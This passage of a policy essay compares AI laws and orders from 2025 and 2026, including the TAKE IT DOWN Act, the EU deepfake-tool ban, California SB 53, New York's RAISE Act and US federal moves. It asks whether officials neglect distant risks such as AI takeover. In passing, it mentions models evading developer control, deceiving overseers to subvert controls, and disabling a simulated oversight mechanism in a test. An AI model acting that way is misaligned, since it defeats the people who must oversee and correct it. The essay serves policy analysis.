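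Congress passed the bill on 28 April 2025 and President Trump signed it on 19 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The criminal ban applied immediately, and platforms had a year to set up a removal process, so the whole law was in effect more than five months before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The electoral horizon predicts this timing, since members of Congress could show voters a law that was already working. The harm also has an obvious culprit, the person who published the image, and most of the law's direct cost falls on platforms.

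The law is only partly about AI. It mentions AI in its definition of a forged image but places no specific duties on companies that build image generators. Congress treated deepfakes as a new form of an older abuse, publishing real intimate images. It wrote nearly identical offences for the two, but legislators who want to prevent an AI takeover have no similar offence to copy.

The European Union went further and banned the tools themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act of 2024 to prohibit selling, supplying or using AI systems to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and its provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The preamble justifies the ban by the "widespread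 use" of these systems and calls the need for it urgent.

The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, so companies had just over four months to prepare. The next European Parliament election is not until June 2029, so members did not need to hurry to protect their seats. National governments, which also had to agree, face elections at different times.

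### The duties that Europe postponed

The same regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028.

A European Union regulation bans deepfake tools within months but delays broader safety duties for high-risk AI by over a year. Psychological distance can't explain that delay, because the duties cover harms about as close in time as deepfakes, so the contrast is weaker evidence of short-sightedness than it looks. The EU lists the risks the duties address as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. "Unpredictable behaviour" comes closest to loss of control, but the provision mostly concerns software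 that makes bad decisions about people, not AI takeover. For example, someone could miss out on a job this week because of a biased hiring system.

The AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which the postponement does not affect. The Act's preamble mentions unintended problems of control among the risks of these models, and their developers' duties began in August 2025. The European rules most relevant to an AI takeover were therefore already in force when legislators delayed the rules on hiring software.

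The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and the national authorities that would supervise them, were not ready. Without them, compliance would have cost much more than legislators expected in 2024. This reason is serious because a company can't easily show that its system meets an unfinished standard, although the maker of a nudification app doesn't need a standard to stop selling it.

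But procrastination can be part of the reason governments are not ready. The AI Act had given national governments until August 2025 to set up national authorities. The sequence also resembles the earlier example of an official who accepts a future duty and then postpones it as the deadline nears. Negotiators reached their deal on 7 May 2026, less than three months before the original deadline, according to William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Unlike the official in the example, who had learned nothing new, European legislators had learned that the standards were late.

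The European Commission had proposed starting the duties a fixed number of months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Parliament and the national governments rejected this and chose fixed dates. The duties will now begin even if the standards are late again, unless legislators vote for another delay. A second postponement, if made after the standards were finished, would be much stronger evidence of procrastination than the first. Both new dates fall before the 2029 European election, so members of the European Parliament did not postpone the duties past their own next election.

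### Catastrophe laws in California and New York

California's law is the clearest exception to the usual explanation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It concerns "catastrophic risk", which the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

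- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The legislature also lists loss of control in the law's findings, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Developers must report any loss of control that causes death or injury. The largest ones must also explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. This duty matters for a takeover because a dangerous system might act before its developer releases it.

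These rules cover events far less severe than a takeover. A model that evaded control and destroyed $2 billion of property would qualify even if its developer shut it down the next day. The law also provides some early warning. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, even if nobody gets hurt, when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But this excludes deception during a test meant to provoke it, so the experiment in the minister's briefing, in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, would probably not count. The exclusion is sensible, because otherwise careful testing would produce a stream of incident reports. Large developers must still publish summaries of their risk assessments, so some test results should become public that way.

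SB 53 was Newsom's second chance to sign such a law. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* analysis had linked that bill to the "loss of control of autonomous AI systems" and proposed mandatory third-party audits. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, with too little regard for how people would use them.

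Newsom's two decisions are the most useful comparison in the record because the same official considered much the same danger twice. He was in his last permitted term as governor both times, so seeking re-election to that office can't explain the change, though he may have had other offices in mind. A catastrophe was at most a year closer in 2025. The bill had changed much more. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, whose report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 put those recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, but it does not require outside audits.

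SB 53 also requires little that large developers were not already doing. The legislature itself noted that the major companies had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and California can seek at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and raises the question of whether rules centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

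New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, shortly after Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul therefore risked a federal challenge over a harm that had not happened. But she thought the bill's broad obligations were not specific enough, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and she agreed changes with the legislature before signing.

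New York's amended RAISE Act, in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 almost word for word, including a model evading control. Its findings mention catastrophic risks but don't name loss of control. The act is tougher than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report most critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must pay the running costs of the state office that administers the law. But the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

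It also moved the law's start from March 2026, 90 days after it became law, to 1 January 2027, two months after an election in which Hochul sought another term. Of all the dates here, this one best fits the electoral explanation, because a governor could campaign on having signed an AI safety law before companies had to bear its costs. But an ordinary explanation also fits, since the state had to create a new office and laws often start on 1 January, as SB 53 did. Companies that already complied with California's law also had less to fear from an earlier start.

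### What separates the cases

The table compares the measures. Its cost column covers only the main direct costs and excludes what governments spend on enforcement.

| Measure | Harm | Had it already happened? | When duties begin | Who pays | Next election for those who passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent | Yes | At once for offenders, after a year for platforms | Platforms | November 2026, 17 months after signing |
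| EU nudification ban | Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Yes | Four months after the regulation came into force | AI providers | June 2029 |
| EU high-risk duties | Bias, errors and security flaws | Yes, in part | December 2027 and August 2028, after a postponement | AI providers and business users | June 2029 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe, including loss of control | No | Three months after signing | AI developers | November 2026, 13 months after signing |
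| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe, including loss of control | No | A year after signing, after a postponement | AI developers | November 2026, 11 months after signing |

Whether a harm had already happened does not predict how soon the duties began. California's developers had three months to prepare for a law about a hypothetical catastrophe, while American platforms had a year to prepare to remove images already circulating. The longest wait is for rules on harms that are at least partly present. Companies pay in every row of the table, so these laws provide little evidence about the budget half of claim 4. The funding of AI testing institutes is better evidence.

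The laws differ more in what they require. The deepfake laws are prohibitions, and one of them can send people to prison, while the catastrophe laws mostly require companies to write down what they are doing and report when it goes wrong. Neither state requires developers to prove that a model is safe or gives officials a general power to stop a release. Officials have been willing to legislate about loss of control, but so far they have imposed only mild requirements.

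Differences in the strength of the evidence could explain the contrast without any appeal to distance. The evidence for misuse is stronger, and prison is easier to justify for a harm with known victims than for one that experts dispute. Where evidence is thin, requiring companies to disclose more is a reasonable first step, and it could supply the evidence for a stricter law later. California's legislators had an expert report and hearings to inform them, and New York's findings likewise emphasise the need for timely information.

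Misuse also has an identifiable culprit. Congress could target anyone who "knowingly" publishes an image, and in June 2026 the White House could tell prosecutors to pursue people who hack with AI. When a model acts on its own, there may be no such person to charge. California partly addressed this by asking whether the model's conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it. Because a model can't be imprisoned, the penalties fall on the developer, mainly for breaking its own published rules or hiding information.

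Of the possible explanations, the two Californian bills best support cost. The stricter bill failed and the cheaper one passed, and New York's law became cheaper too. But this doesn't rule out discounting, because an official who discounts the future heavily will also prefer cheap measures. The official in the earlier worked example, who refused to pay 10 to avoid a harm in year 10, would have paid 4 for an equally effective measure. Newsom's two decisions fit an official like that, but they also fit one who takes catastrophe seriously and thinks audits and liability would do more harm than good.

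These five measures from four governments disprove the claims that officials never legislate against an unprecedented harm and that they do so only with distant start dates. The measures can't show how often officials neglect such harms, or why, because there are only five and they differ in more than five ways. Famous laws are also a poor sample, because they leave out nearly all the bills that failed, and anyone who picks them to support or challenge a theory already knows how they turned out. A better study would take every AI bill introduced in the American states in one year. Researchers who didn't know which bills had passed would record the harm each bill addresses and its cost, start date and penalties before comparing the bills that passed with those that failed.

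### Washington in 2026

Claim 5 is that shorter capability timelines reduce neglect. Some prominent forecasters brought their dates forward in early 2026. If officials follow such forecasts, they should pay more attention to loss of control in their 2026 decisions than in those of 2025. A simple reading of the record suggests the opposite, since the two state laws that cover loss of control date from 2025 and the main federal order of 2026 doesn't mention it. This is only weak evidence, because state and federal officials differ in many other ways.

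Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which AI developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify by testing their "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order also rules out using the framework to create compulsory licensing.

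Officials therefore had cyberattacks in mind. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes models that can find unknown software flaws and exploit them with minimal human input. This falls between misuse and loss of control, because the system carries out most of the attack itself, though usually for a human attacker. Officials evidently can worry about autonomous AI when an enemy is using it. The national security practitioners who ranked misuse by adversaries first seem to think similarly.

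A new AI ability is more likely to have prompted the order than a forecast. Anthropic had announced Mythos, its model with unusual hacking skills, and was preparing to release models of that class to the general public in the same week as the order, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Officials could see the problem without accepting a prediction about 2030, because the model already existed. The order is therefore a poor test of whether timelines influence officials, since the danger had come closer at the same time as the evidence for it had improved, and either change could have moved the White House.

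International rivalry also played a part. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists keeping the United States the world leader in AI among the order's aims, alongside cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. Industry also influenced the details. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. That draft would have allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Bargaining over cost would explain why the limit fell to 30 days in the signed order about two weeks later, whereas an official's view of how distant the danger is would not.

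A national security memorandum from the same month comes closer than any other federal text to the language of control. It calls for the AI systems that the military and intelligence agencies use to be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Such a requirement could help against a takeover, but the memorandum is mainly meant to get more AI into use faster, and the control it describes is largely that of a commander over a tool.

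On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, so their use here suggests that officials were more concerned about misuse or rivalry than takeover. This is weak evidence of motive, since officials in a hurry may use whatever power they already have. The episode is better evidence that existing powers let a government act quickly. The department took the models off the market within days, while the minister's testing regime needed three years. Withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its developer from running it internally,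 which is where a takeover might begin.

Trump's public remarks changed more in the autumn than federal policy did. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Later that month he hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On 4 October, 30 days before the midterms, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

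Trump had been trying to rebrand all AI as "super intelligence", so the task force's name doesn't show that he had become more worried about AI as systems that surpass humans drew near. He said its purpose was to make sure that America continues to lead the world in the technology while protecting the interests of Americans. According to the Associated Press, the task force's members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, which suggests that its aims include both consumer protection and military competition.

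Forecasts are unlikely to have caused the change, because they seldom move much in three weeks. Rivalry with China was a constant theme, so it better explains why Trump set limits on guardrails than why he became willing to mention them. The election is a more plausible cause. In the poll by The Argument, far more voters expected AI to cause human extinction than treated AI as a top issue. A politician who knows this has reason to reassure worried voters with an easy gesture, such as a task force announced a month before the vote, but little reason to impose costly rules.

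The timing is only circumstantial evidence. The meeting with company executives alone may have led to the task force, and no public record connects Trump's decision to a particular poll. His later statements are also inconclusive. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November, after the midterms, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He did not return to calling the danger a hoax, which he could have done if he had talked about guardrails only to win votes.
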